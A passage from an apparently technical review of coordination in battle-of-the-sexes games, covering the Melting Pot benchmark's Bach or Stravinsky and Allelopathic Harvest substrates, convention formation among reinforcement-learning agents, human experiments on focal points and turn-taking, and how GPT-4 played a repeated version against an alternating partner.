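Stastny and colleagues' agents chose an option in a single move and saw the result before the next round. In Melting Pot, agents play Bach or Stravinsky by walking around a map and collecting objects, and each agent sees only the part of the map near it. Stastny and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, whereas the strangers in Melting Pot are bots that always pick one option, copy their partner or take turns. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite, and Agapiou and colleagues expanded it in 2022 to more than 50 environments and 250 tests.

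### The test protocol

Melting Pot calls the physical part of an environment (the map, the objects and the rules of movement) the substrate. A scenario puts the agents under test, called the focal population, into a substrate with bots from a background population that the designers trained in advance.

Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but not on the scenarios, so the agents first play with the bots in the test. The agents do no further learning during the test, but an agent can still adjust to a bot within an episode if it learned to do so in training, because its policy can respond to everything it has observed so far.

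A scenario is in resident mode when focal players outnumber bots and in visitor mode when bots outnumber focal players. Leibo and colleagues explain why both matter with the example of a self-driving car company, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can notice the prevailing convention and follow it. Resident mode usually tests whether the cooperation that agents learned together survives a few outsiders.

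The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the total reward in an episode averaged over the focal players. In Bach or Stravinsky, this average depends mostly on how often the focal players match and very little on whose favourite they match on. Suppose four Bach fans and three Stravinsky fans are the focal players, each plays equally often, and they always match. They average (4 × 3 + 3 × 2)/7 = 2.57 per interaction if they meet at Bach and 2.43 if they meet at Stravinsky. Agapiou and colleagues suggest secondary measures, such as the bots' average return and the inequality among the bots, but neither compares the focal Bach fans with the focal Stravinsky fans.

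Both papers put the returns on a common scale by comparing them with those of two reference agents. One acts at random, and the other, called an exploiter, trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward, which gives a rough upper limit on the return.

### From collected objects to a mixed strategy

Bach or Stravinsky is one of the Melting Pot substrates whose names contain "in the matrix". Players pick up objects that represent either Bach or Stravinsky, and each player's inventory counts how many of each kind it has collected. When one player hits another with an "interaction beam", the game turns both inventories into mixed strategies. A player holding b Bach objects and s Stravinsky objects plays Bach with probability b/(b + s). Each player receives the expected payoff of the two mixed strategies rather than the payoff of a random draw.

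In the 2022 version, every inventory starts with one object of each kind, so no player can commit completely. A player who collects five Bach objects holds 6 and 1, and plays Bach with probability 6/7. If the Bach fan and the Stravinsky fan both do this, the Bach fan earns

3 × (6/7 × 6/7) + 2 × (1/7 × 1/7) = 110/49 ≈ 2.24.

The other cases follow in the same way. The first number in each cell is the Bach fan's payoff.

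| | Stravinsky fan holds mostly Bach | Stravinsky fan holds mostly Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan holds mostly Bach** | 2.24, 1.53 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| **Bach fan holds mostly Stravinsky** | 0.61, 0.61 | 1.53, 2.24 |

The outcomes rank in the same order as in the original game, but the differences between them are smaller, with a mismatch yielding 0.61 instead of 0. If each training run settles on a convention at random, agents from different runs average 1.25 with each other, as in the one-shot game. With their own training partners, they average 1.89 in Melting Pot and 2.5 in the one-shot game. A cross-play test on this substrate would therefore show a smaller gap even if the agents' conventions were just as incompatible.

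Two players who collect nothing still hold one of each resource and earn 1.25 each. They spend no time collecting and get about twice what two fully stocked players get from a mismatch.

A mixed inventory doesn't raise a player's expected payoff against an unknown partner. The 40% threshold from the one-shot game applies to the partner's share of Bach objects, so a Bach fan should collect only Bach objects if that share is above the threshold and only Stravinsky objects if it is below. Suppose the partner is equally likely to hold six Bach objects and one Stravinsky object or the reverse. A Bach fan who also holds six Bach and one Stravinsky then averages 1.43, one with an even inventory averages 1.25, and one with six Stravinsky and one Bach averages 1.07. The even inventory only narrows the range of possible payoffs.

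Players can see their own inventories but not anyone else's. An agent can watch which objects a partner picks up, as long as the partner is within the 11-by-11 window of squares that the agent sees. After an interaction, it can also infer the partner's choice from its own reward, since a Bach fan holding 6 and 1 earns either 2.24 or 0.61 in the table above, and use that information in the next interaction.

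Agapiou and colleagues provide two substrates, Arena and Repeated. Arena has four Bach fans with blue avatars and four Stravinsky fans with orange ones. Only players with different roles can interact, and each player can choose whom to approach. Repeated has one player of each role. After an interaction, both players disappear for 50 steps in Arena and 5 steps in Repeated, and their inventories reset. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10% chance of ending after every further 100 steps. Trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in an episode of Repeated, so an agent that needs one mismatch to recognise its partner's rule would lose little reward.

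### The eight-player scenarios

Agapiou and colleagues describe seven scenarios for Arena.

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | Recommended play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One Bach fan | Seven that always pick Bach | Pick Bach |
| 1 | One Bach fan | Seven that always pick Stravinsky | Yield and pick Stravinsky |
| 2 | Seven | One that always picks the same option | Keep the learned equilibrium |
| 3 | Seven | Three that always pick Bach | Keep the learned equilibrium |
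| 4 | Seven | Three that always pick Stravinsky | Keep the learned equilibrium |
| 5 | One Bach fan | Seven that switch after every two interactions, starting with Stravinsky | Follow the current option |
| 6 | One Bach fan | Seven that switch after every two interactions, starting with Bach | Follow the current option |

Only an agent that does well in both scenario 0 and scenario 1 has shown that it can detect a convention. A Bach fan that has learned only to pick Bach gets the best result in scenario 0 without noticing anything about its partners, but fails in scenario 1. A Bach fan that always picks Stravinsky gets the opposite results.

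The player counts for scenarios 3 and 4 cannot be right, because seven focal players and three bots make ten, and Arena has eight places. There are probably five focal players, as in the same paper's corresponding scenarios for chicken.

If there are five focal players, the recommended play is doubtful. The bots in scenarios 3 and 4 take places for Stravinsky fans, and there are only four such places, so the focal players would be four Bach fans and one Stravinsky fan. Each Bach fan would then have four possible partners, three of them bots.

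Suppose the focal population has settled on Stravinsky, the bots always pick Bach, and a focal Bach fan meets all four of its partners equally often. If it keeps choosing Stravinsky, it matches only its one focal partner and averages 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. If it switches to Bach, it averages at least 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. If the population has instead settled on Bach and the bots always pick Stravinsky, the same player averages 0.75 by keeping to Bach and at least 1.5 by switching. Residents could seek out the one focal Stravinsky fan, but four of them would have to share it, and it vanishes for 50 steps after every interaction. Residents therefore score higher by switching to the bots' choice when it differs from their convention, and the bots give them no reason to switch when it matches.

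Scenario 2 rewards residents who keep to their own convention, because there is only one bot and three of a Bach fan's four partners are fellow residents. If the residents play Bach and the bot plays Stravinsky, a Bach fan's average payoff is 2.25 for keeping to Bach and 0.5 for switching. If the residents play Stravinsky and the bot plays Bach, the average is 1.5 for keeping to Stravinsky and 0.75 for switching.

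According to the paper, residents should keep their equilibrium "if they have one". These scenarios can test how stable a population's convention is only if the population has settled on one.

In scenarios 5 and 6, the prevailing option keeps changing, so the visitor has to know where the bots are in their cycle. Repeating the last partner's choice produces a match only half the time, because the bots switch after every two interactions. If each bot counts its own interactions, the seven bots may also switch at different times, and the visitor would have to track each one separately.

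### The two-player scenarios

Repeated has eight scenarios, each with one focal player and one bot. In two, the bot always picks the focal player's favourite option, and in another two it always picks the other option. In two more, it imperfectly copies the focal player's previous choice. In the last two, it alternates between Bach and Stravinsky, switching after every interaction in one and after every three in the other.

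The table compares the payoffs per interaction that two simple rules would earn with the payoff from the best response. It assumes pure choices and ignores the opening rounds.

| Bot | Always pick own favourite | Copy the bot's last choice | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the focal player's favourite (two scenarios) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always picks the other option (two scenarios) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
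| Copies the focal player's last choice (two scenarios) | 3 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Switches after every interaction | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Switches after every three interactions | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| **Average over the eight scenarios** | 1.88 | 1.77 | 2.63 |

The best response is to give way to a bot that always plays the other option, to keep playing one's own preferred option against a copying bot, and to alternate in step with a bot that takes turns. None of these rules works against every bot. An agent that copies its partner is nearly perfect with bots that never switch but never matches a bot that switches every time. With another copier it averages 1.25 if the openings are random, because two copiers that start on different options never match.

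An average over these scenarios can also be misleading. A Bach fan and a Stravinsky fan who each insist on their own favourite would earn nothing together, yet they average 1.88 in the tests. A pair that has settled on always picking Bach averages only 1.63. The stubborn pair scores higher because half of the bots either already favour the focal player's choice or follow it, and because the tests never pair one focal player with another. The individual scenarios are a better test of whether agents can follow a partner's convention, especially the two in which the bot insists on the option the focal player likes less.

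### The baseline agents

Agapiou and colleagues tested three learning algorithms. ACB (Actor-Critic Baseline) is a standard method that learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward. V-MPO is another general-purpose method. OPRE was designed for settings with several agents, and during training it can use what the other players observe. All three have a memory network, so they could in principle learn to respond to a partner's earlier choices. Agapiou and colleagues also tested prosocial variants, which share reward between players during training and so optimise the group's average return.

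Each algorithm had three training runs per substrate, and each agent trained for a billion steps. For Arena, each run trained eight agents, one for each player slot. For Repeated, each run trained two Bach fans and two Stravinsky fans, and every episode paired one of each, so an agent met only two partners in training. Both partners were learning at the same time and under the same payoffs, so all four agents had reason to settle on the same convention and little reason to learn to handle another.

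During testing, the focal players always came from a single training run, so residents had trained together and the protocol never paired agents from different runs.

Agapiou and colleagues publish the results for Arena and Repeated as learning curves showing the mean and standard deviation over the three runs, without a table of final scores. Across the whole suite, ACB did best, followed by V-MPO and OPRE, but they caution that this ranking is not definitive because they did not tune each algorithm carefully. They don't include Bach or Stravinsky in the groups of substrates where they say the agents failed to generalise at all, or in those where they single out the prosocial variants as doing well.

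A mean over three runs is a poor summary when runs can settle on different conventions. If each run is equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, the three runs will not all agree three quarters of the time. The mean in scenario 1 then combines runs that match the Stravinsky bots easily with runs that hardly match them at all, and the middling score could look like moderate adaptability in every run.

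A later public contest did not add to these results, because Bach or Stravinsky is not among the four substrates listed by its host, AIcrowd. The closest is Allelopathic Harvest, where players who prefer different-coloured berries share one field.

### Scores from the 2021 version

Leibo and colleagues report numbers for an earlier eight-player version with different rules. An agent's role could change from one episode to the next. After an interaction, the player with the lower reward left the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the other stayed in. Inventories apparently started empty, since that is the paper's default and it lists no exception for this substrate. If so, collecting one object would fully commit a player to a strategy.

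In one visitor scenario the bots always picked Bach, and in the other they always picked Stravinsky. A further test, called universalisation, filled all eight places with copies of a single trained agent. The table shows average returns per focal player. A3C is the earlier name for ACB.

| Agent | With its training partners | Visiting Bach pickers | Visiting Stravinsky pickers | Eight copies of one agent |
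|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 10.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10.6 |
| OPRE | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| V-MPO | 7.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Prosocial A3C | 10.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 10.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 8.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Exploiter | – | 14.9 | 6.5 | – |

The scores in the first column suggest that A3C and OPRE agents had learned to match almost every time. An episode typically had four rounds, and a matched pair earns 5 in total. If the four players on the less favoured side each interact once per round and always match, the average over all eight players is 4 × 4 × 5/8 = 10. A random agent scored 0.4.

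The exploiter's scores show how much a visitor could earn. The exploiter earned more than twice as much with Bach pickers as with Stravinsky pickers. Leibo and colleagues describe the visitor as playing either role, but then the two scenarios would be mirror images and the exploiter should have done about equally well in both. The visitor was probably always or nearly always a Bach fan, as it is in the 2022 version. A Bach fan that matches at Bach earns 3 and stays in the game, since its partner earns only 2. If it matches at Stravinsky, it earns 2 and has to sit out 200 steps. The rule for removing players would therefore have made yielding worse for the visitor than the payoffs alone suggest.

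With the exploiter's score as the benchmark, A3C got 56% of the available return with Bach pickers and 26% with Stravinsky pickers. OPRE got 60% and 20%. An agent that adapted to its partners would have scored similarly in both scenarios.

### Whether the populations settled on one convention

Neither paper reports how often the trained agents met at Bach and how often at Stravinsky, so a reader has to infer their conventions from the scores. The 2021 scores for A3C and OPRE are fairly good evidence of a convention. Their agents matched well with their training partners and with copies of themselves. Matching with copies means that a single policy could play both roles, including the one that has to give way. The agents also did much better with Bach pickers than with Stravinsky pickers. The simplest explanation is that both populations had settled on Bach.

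The results for V-MPO are less clear. It got 13% of the exploiter's return with Bach pickers and 35% with Stravinsky pickers, and its prosocial variant got 4% and 34%. These results are consistent with populations that leaned towards Stravinsky, but the populations also scored lower in training, so they may not have settled firmly on a convention.

Even if this reading is right, it is weak evidence of how often each convention emerges. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once on each substrate, so the differences between A3C and V-MPO could come from the algorithms or from chance. The LOLA experiment described earlier is better evidence that the same algorithm can reach different outcomes in this kind of game.

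The prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE matched well in training but got between 11% and 15% of the exploiter's return with both kinds of bot. If they had merely settled on one option, they should have done well with the bots that picked it. Leibo and colleagues attribute the poor results of prosocial agents here and in the stag hunt to overfitting. They argue that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies in training, which defectors can then exploit. That explanation doesn't fit this game well, because players gain nothing by miscoordinating and each bot picks one option every time. Agents that share all rewards may instead come to depend on their partners for part of the work, such as seeking out a partner and firing the beam. Eight copies of one prosocial agent did a little worse than the trained group, which is consistent with this explanation but not conclusive.

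Pure Coordination, another substrate in the 2021 suite, helps separate the effect of conventions from that of conflicting preferences. It is the pure coordination problem described earlier, with three options. A3C averaged 4.4 with its training partners. When it visited bots that always picked the first, second or third option, it got 73%, 34% and 50% of the exploiter's return, respectively. These scores were uneven, as in Bach or Stravinsky, so the poor results with unfamiliar conventions do not depend on a conflict of interest.

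The 2021 paper has no resident scenario for Bach or Stravinsky, but has one for Pure Coordination, in which seven focal agents meet one bot that favours a single option. A3C scored 4.0 there, compared with 4.4 in training, so a lone outsider did little damage. The calculation for the 2022 scenario with one bot suggests that the same should hold when preferences conflict. These results don't show that residents would cope with three outsiders, who can make up most of a Bach fan's possible partners in Bach or Stravinsky.

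### Bots with fixed rules as strangers

To build a background bot, Leibo and colleagues decide what it should do, reward it during training for events that produce that behaviour, and check the result over 10 to 30 episodes with other bots. When one reward cannot easily produce the behaviour, such as cleaning a river only when others do, they train several simple skills and link them with a short script. In the Arena scenarios, the stubborn bots learned to choose Bach or Stravinsky regardless of their own preference.

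A population that settled on Stravinsky through self-play would at first look to a visitor much like a group of stubborn Stravinsky bots, but its members could respond quite differently to a mismatch. A stubborn bot never gives way, so an agent that yields to it will always succeed. Two agents from different training runs might both yield after a mismatch and miss each other again in the next round, or both wait for the other to yield. The copying bots come closest to the problem of both players yielding, but the recommended response to them is to hold firm, and two agents that both do this will keep missing each other if they start on different options.

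High scores in Melting Pot would therefore show that an agent can recognise a fixed habit and respond to it, but not that two separately trained agents with this ability could settle on the same choice. To test that, a developer could train several populations on the same substrate, count how often each one meets at Bach and at Stravinsky, and pair Bach fans from one run with Stravinsky fans from another. Developers may use the substrate freely, so this test would not require changing it.

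## Allelopathic Harvest: one convention for players with different tastes

In Melting Pot's Bach or Stravinsky, players meet in pairs, so a player can coordinate with one partner and fail to coordinate with the next. In Allelopathic Harvest, another Melting Pot game, sixteen players share one field of berry plants, and what each can eat depends on what all of them have planted.

### The game

The field has 348 plants, 116 each in red, green and blue. Players eat ripe berries by walking over them and can use a planting beam to change an unripe berry's colour. A player earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In the version Agapiou and colleagues describe, eight players prefer red, eight prefer green and nobody prefers blue.

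Berries ripen faster when their colour is more common. On each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour. A field of a single colour, or monoculture, therefore produces three times as many berries as the field players start with. The table shows what this is worth over an episode of 2,000 steps. It assumes that the field has these colours from the start, players eat berries as soon as they ripen, and all sixteen eat equal shares.

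| Colours in the field | Berries ripened | Return of a player who prefers red | Return of a player who prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 404 | 34 | 34 |
| Half red, half green | 606 | 57 | 57 |
| All red | 1,211 | 151 | 76 |
| All green | 1,211 | 76 | 151 |

This is a battle of the sexes between two groups. Every player does better in either monoculture than in a mixed field, but the groups prefer different monocultures.

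Unlike a single round of Bach or Stravinsky, Allelopathic Harvest also allows any mixture of the two outcomes. If a share x of the field is red and the rest is green, the harvest of red berries is proportional to x² and the harvest of green berries to (1 − x)². A player who prefers red then earns in proportion to 2x² + (1 − x)², which rises with x once x is above 1/3. A player who prefers green earns in proportion to x² + 2(1 − x)², which rises with x only above 2/3. Between a third and two thirds red, each group gains by adding its own colour. Once red passes two thirds, players who prefer green also gain from more red. These thresholds correspond to the 2/5 and 3/5 in the two-player game.

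The equal shares give the less favoured group a reason to give way. If each group instead ate only its own colour in a field that was half red and half green, every player would earn 76, the same as in the monoculture they like less.

The game also has a free-rider problem, which Bach or Stravinsky lacks. Planting takes time that a player could spend eating, and everyone shares the benefit. If only one plant in a red field is still green, replanting it red adds about 7 berries over a whole episode, and the planter's share is less than half a berry. Players who agree on the colour would still rather someone else did the planting.

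Players can also zap each other with a beam. One hit freezes a player for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps removes the player for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

### Training 24 agents with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, trained agents on a larger version of the game with 24 players, 685 plants, five colours and episodes of 8,000 steps. By default, four groups of six agents each preferred a different colour, and none preferred the fifth. Each agent had its own neural network, learned only from its own rewards and played in every episode. The agents were model-free, meaning that they adjusted their behaviour gradually from experience instead of using knowledge of the rules to plan ahead. Köster and colleagues wanted to know whether learning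 closer to habit than to reasoning could produce a convention.

In this version, the chance of ripening grows faster than linearly with the number of plants. The formula in the paper's appendix must contain a misprint, because it gives probabilities far above 1 for a large monoculture. A steeper curve makes mixed fields less productive, so the less favoured group does better in the other group's monoculture than in an evenly divided field, even one where each group eats only its own colour. It also narrows the range of mixes in which the groups want to shift the field in opposite directions. If the chance of ripening grew with the cube of the number of plants, that range would be 44% to 56% red instead of one third to two thirds.

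Köster and colleagues prove that every monoculture is an equilibrium if a single agent can change only a small part of the field and does not value its favourite colour too highly. Their proof doesn't cover Melting Pot's ripening rule, under which their limit on how strongly an agent can prefer a colour would allow no preference at all. But if players share the harvest equally, a lone player who replanted part of a monoculture in its favourite colour would still be worse off, so every monoculture is probably an equilibrium there too.

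They then separated the game's two problems by varying the starting field and the agents' tastes.

| Field at the start | Tastes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All one colour | All agents alike | Highest return |
| All one colour | Four equal groups | Highest harvest, with unequal rewards |
| Five colours, evenly mixed | All agents alike | Lower return, because agents free-ride |
| Five colours, evenly mixed | Four equal groups | Lowest return, because agents free-ride and disagree about the colour |

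Agents who started in a yellow field learned to leave it yellow, although most of them preferred another colour. Köster and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that the same happened when all 24 agents preferred red. The thresholds above suggest that the field stayed yellow because the first red plants lower everyone's return, including that of players who prefer red, and no single agent can plant enough to get past that stage.

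When agents with identical tastes started from a mixed field, they stopped adding to the leading colour once it covered about 58% of the plants. Beyond that point, each agent did better by eating. Under Melting Pot's ripening rule, a colour covering 58% of the field yields only about a third of what it would yield as a monoculture (0.58² = 0.34), and the loss is greater with the steeper curve. Since these agents had the same tastes, an incomplete monoculture is not evidence of conflicting preferences.

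With four equal groups, the agents also struggled to get started, zapping each other more and eating fewer berries than agents that all shared one taste. Köster and colleagues call this the start-up problem. An agent that plants early risks wasting its effort, because the population may settle on another colour or on none.

### What decides the colour

Köster and colleagues increased the number of agents who preferred yellow and divided the rest equally among red, green and blue. When the yellow group was below a certain size, agents did very little to spread the most common colour. Above that size, their planting rose quickly to the level at which free-riding set in. A large yellow group was necessary for a high harvest, and all seven runs with high harvests had a lot of yellow, but some runs with a large yellow group still failed.

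In a longer experiment, groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents started from a mixed field. Each group first learned to plant its favourite colour. Later the blue group began to plant red, the favourite of the group of 11, and the yellow group followed. Red eventually dominated, although fewer than half of the agents preferred it. Total planting fell during training, which suggests that agents spent less time undoing each other's work. Köster and colleagues report similar results with other seeds.

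Köster and colleagues measure how far a population follows a convention by comparing the field with the one they would expect if every agent planted only its favourite colour. For these groups, the expected shares are 46%, 21%, 17% and 17%. The measure assumes that all agents are equally able to plant. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a version of the game in which half of each group can move only every second turn, so the faster players could plant more than their share without any convention. Köster and colleagues also count a field where no colour dominates as a convention, because it is stable. It isn't a convention in the sense used here, because the agents haven't coordinated on anything.

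Köster and colleagues found that a smaller group with a very strong preference could pull the field towards its own colour. They put 16 agents with a mild preference in one group and 8 in another, and raised the reward that the smaller group got for its favourite berries. The two-colour calculation above suggests why the strong preference could prevail. If a favourite berry is worth t times as much as any other, its fans gain from planting more of it once its share of the field exceeds 1/(1 + t). That threshold is a third when t = 2 but only 9% when t = 10, so agents with strong tastes keep planting a colour that is still rare.

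Having a few enthusiasts did not help a group in the same way. In another experiment, three groups of eight had the same average reward for their favourite berry, 3, but in one group the individual rewards ranged from 2 to 5. Over six runs, the groups with uniform tastes generally did better, although Köster and colleagues had expected the keenest agents to lead the way.

With four equal groups, the colour that Köster and colleagues made brighter than the others spread, probably because the agents' visual networks respond more strongly to bright objects. They compare this to Thomas Schelling's focal points, options that people choose because they stand out. A bright colour could help agents from separate training runs coordinate, since every run would tend towards the same convention. But this would depend on all the agents seeing the field in the same way, and Köster and colleagues did not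 pair agents from different runs.

Punishment did not help agents agree in Köster and colleagues' experiment, where populations settled more firmly on one colour when the zapping beam was disabled. Agents had no reason to use the beam only against those who broke a norm, and zapping a competitor also left more berries for the agent that fired. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) uses a sixteen-player version of the game to study how agents can learn norms from punishment they observe.

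### Switching within an episode

The blue and yellow groups switched to red over a long period of training. An agent that meets strangers would have to switch within an episode. To test whether agents could do this, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. They filled the 24 places in each episode by drawing networks at random, with repeats, so red would have the most supporters in some episodes and another colour would in others. Agents that recognised which colour had the most supporters could have chosen that colour in each episode.

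They did not learn to do so, and the populations appeared to follow a convention shaped by the overall mix of tastes, whoever was present. This is the study's closest test of play with unfamiliar partners, and the result is discouraging because the agents had the chance to learn flexibility in training. Stastny and colleagues' norm-adaptive agents could switch, but only because their designers built in that ability.

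### Visitors and residents

The Melting Pot scenarios put such agents among bots with an established convention. Agapiou and colleagues describe three:

- Four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant green. The recommended play is to accept green.
- Four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant red, so the convention already suits the visitors.
- Fourteen focal players, most of whom prefer red, meet two bots that plant either red or green. If the bots plant against the residents' convention, the residents should punish them.

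Agapiou and colleagues publish these results only as learning curves. The game was also in the later public contest, but according to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the contest scaled scores against the 2022 baselines. A score above 1 means an entry beat the best baseline, but it does not show whether the entry's agents had adapted to the bots.

Leibo and colleagues report results for the 2021 version, in which red berries gave every trained agent a reward of 2. The agents therefore had no conflicting tastes in training and encountered them only in the tests. In the resident scenario, a single bot kept planting green berries. The table shows the average return per focal player.

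| Agent | With its training partners | Four visitors among twelve green planters | Residents with one green planter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 63.8 | 137.5 | 42.6 |
| OPRE | 61.4 | 140.3 | 36.4 |
| V-MPO | 33.1 | 125.5 | 60.7 |
| Prosocial A3C | 60.4 | 14.0 | 37.9 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 92.4 | 39.1 | 50.6 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 48.5 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Exploiter | – | 161.2 | 66.8 |

The three selfish algorithms appear to have done well as visitors. They got between 78% and 87% of the exploiter's return, although A3C and OPRE had done badly in Bach or Stravinsky when the bots picked Stravinsky. All three also earned more than twice as much as they did with their own training partners, even though the berries were worth half as much to them.

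Free-riding is the most likely explanation. On average, at most about 1,211 berries can ripen in an episode. If the four A3C visitors ate mostly green berries, they ate about 550, or 45% of that maximum, while making up a quarter of the players. Because the bots did the planting, an agent that never plants and eats whatever is ripe would do well here without recognising any convention.

Comparing the two visitor scenarios from 2022 would not settle the question either. An agent that only eats and an agent that has worked out the convention and follows it would both score about twice as high among red planters as among green ones, because red berries give them double the reward. The equivalent comparison works in Bach or Stravinsky because visitors cannot match without collecting the right objects. In Allelopathic Harvest, the comparison can identify visitors that insist on planting red, but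 distinguishing those that only eat from those that follow the convention would require a record of what visitors plant while green is still incomplete.

As visitors, the prosocial agents got only 9% to 24% of the exploiter's return. They may have kept planting red to help a group that preferred green, but Leibo and colleagues do not report what they planted.

Resident A3C agents lost a third of their usual return when a single outsider joined them, and OPRE agents lost 41%. In Pure Coordination, A3C agents had lost less than a tenth. A stubborn bot in that game spoils only its own encounters, whereas a bot that replants the shared field in Allelopathic Harvest slows the harvest for all sixteen players. V-MPO agents, however, earned nearly twice as much with the outsider as without it. Their population had done poorly in training, and a bot that planted steadily, even in the wrong colour,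 may have been more useful to them than another V-MPO agent. Each algorithm had only one training run, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

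## Turn-taking by people and by language models

Köster and colleagues' agents kept to one convention even when the players around them changed. People can do better when they play the same partner repeatedly, because they often take turns. In a single encounter, neither player can return a concession later, and people in experiments also have trouble coordinating.

### Strangers who meet once

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, studied a one-shot, symmetric version of the game under four conditions: no communication, messages from one player about which option he planned to choose, one round of messages from both players, and three successive rounds of messages from both. Communication significantly increased the frequency of equilibrium play, and one-way messages were the most effective. Two-way messages produced more conflict, but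 a single round still helped, and three rounds helped more.

One-way messages work because only one player can propose an outcome. If the Bach fan announces Bach, the Stravinsky fan earns 2 by going along and 0 by refusing. The economist Gary Charness notes that the outcome depends on who gets to speak. The messages solve the coordination problem, but the players would still disagree about who should send them.

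When both players send messages, the messages themselves can conflict. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 from the first table, suppose the players follow their messages if these agree and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected 1.2. Choosing a message is then itself a battle of the sexes, with a payoff of 1.2 instead of 0 for a mismatch. If each player announces their own favourite with probability a, the Bach fan expects 3(1 − a) + 1.2a from announcing Bach and 2a + 1.2(1 − a) from announcing Stravinsky. The two are equal when a = 9/13, about 69%. The messages then agree for 43% of pairs, and the other pairs still match 48% of the time, so 70% match overall, compared with 48% without messages.

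The same calculation for three rounds gives 80%. Further rounds would add almost nothing, because each player's expected payoff in this equilibrium is always below the 2 they would get by giving way. Players also lose less by insisting when more rounds remain, and in the first of three rounds they would announce their own favourite 96% of the time. The four conditions rank in the same order in the model as in the experiment, though people may have reached that order by other reasoning.

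An asymmetry between the players can help them coordinate even if nobody speaks. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993), one player could either play the game or take a certain payoff. If that payoff is 2.5, a Bach fan who turns it down can gain only by matching at Bach, so a partner who follows this reasoning, called forward induction, should choose Bach. The option did change how people played, but Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction. They attribute part of the effect to a simpler cause, which is that offering the option to only one player made that player's favourite stand out.

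Options that stand out for other reasons, such as being better known, help people coordinate much less when their preferences conflict. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building. When matching paid both players the same, 90% chose the better-known Sears Tower, so two people drawn at random would match 82% of the time. When matching paid one player $100 and the other $101, only 60% chose the Sears Tower. If that share was the same in both roles, a random pair would match 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from tossing coins.

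*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* considers level-k thinking as one explanation for miscoordination. In this account, people start with a simple guess about the other player and reason only a few steps further. They give way if they expect the other to go for the extra dollar, and insist if they expect the other to give way. Two people who reason to the same depth then both insist or both give way, so they fail to coordinate even though each has thought about the other.

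The skyscraper payoffs were hypothetical, but Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes and found that raising them did not improve coordination when payoffs were unequal. Coordination stayed close to the level of the mixed equilibrium. This result matters for any plan to let agents coordinate on whatever stands out. In Köster and colleagues' berry game, agents with different tastes did settle on a bright colour, but they had a long training period together in which to do so.

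### Taking turns in repeated play

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people playing the game repeatedly often converged on a fairer solution, alternating between each player's favourite option. According to the paper, Lau and Mui (2008) showed that alternating solves the coordination problem efficiently and gives the players a high joint payoff.

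Turn-taking is an equilibrium of the repeated game, although Akata and colleagues say that it is not a straightforward one. If the partner will alternate whatever happens, a player who departs from the pattern earns 0 in that round and gains nothing later. The same holds for any fixed sequence in which the players always match. Ten rounds allow 1,024 such sequences, and 252 of them give each player their favourite outcome five times, so turn-taking is one of many possible conventions and not the only fair one.

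Two strangers who both intend to take turns must also coordinate on whose favourite comes first. If each starts with the other's favourite, out of courtesy, and both switch every round, they never match. A better rule is to choose at random until the first match and then alternate. A pair using this rule fails to match in only one round on average, as would two norm-adaptive agents with the same two welfare functions. The rule depends on the players' shared history, so they don't need to agree beforehand on who goes first, but both must use it.

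### GPT-4 and a partner who alternates

Akata and colleagues tested whether language models could go along with turn-taking. Their 2023 preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, and added an experiment with people. All these models are now several generations old.

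In this version of the game, a couple chooses between football and ballet. Matching at football pays 10 to the first player and 7 to the second, matching at ballet pays 7 and 10, and a mismatch pays nothing. The prompts described the payoffs in plain terms and called the options F and J. In each of ten rounds, a model received the full history of moves and scores and answered with a single letter. Each model played every other model, a copy of itself, and three simple programs. Two of the programs each chose one option in every round. The third alternated, starting with the option its partner preferred.

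GPT-4 earned more than the other players on average. It did well against programs that kept choosing one option, such as the one that always chose football. But it chose its own favourite in every round with the alternating program, so the two matched only half the time. The table shows how much this reduces its payoff over ten rounds.

| GPT-4's play against the alternating program | GPT-4's points | The program's points |
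|---|---|---|
| Always its own favourite | 50 | 35 |
| Its own favourite for four rounds, then in step | 71 | 65 |
| In step from the first round | 85 | 85 |

Insisting therefore hurt GPT-4 as well as its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 also refused to cooperate again after a single defection, but this refusal earned it more points.

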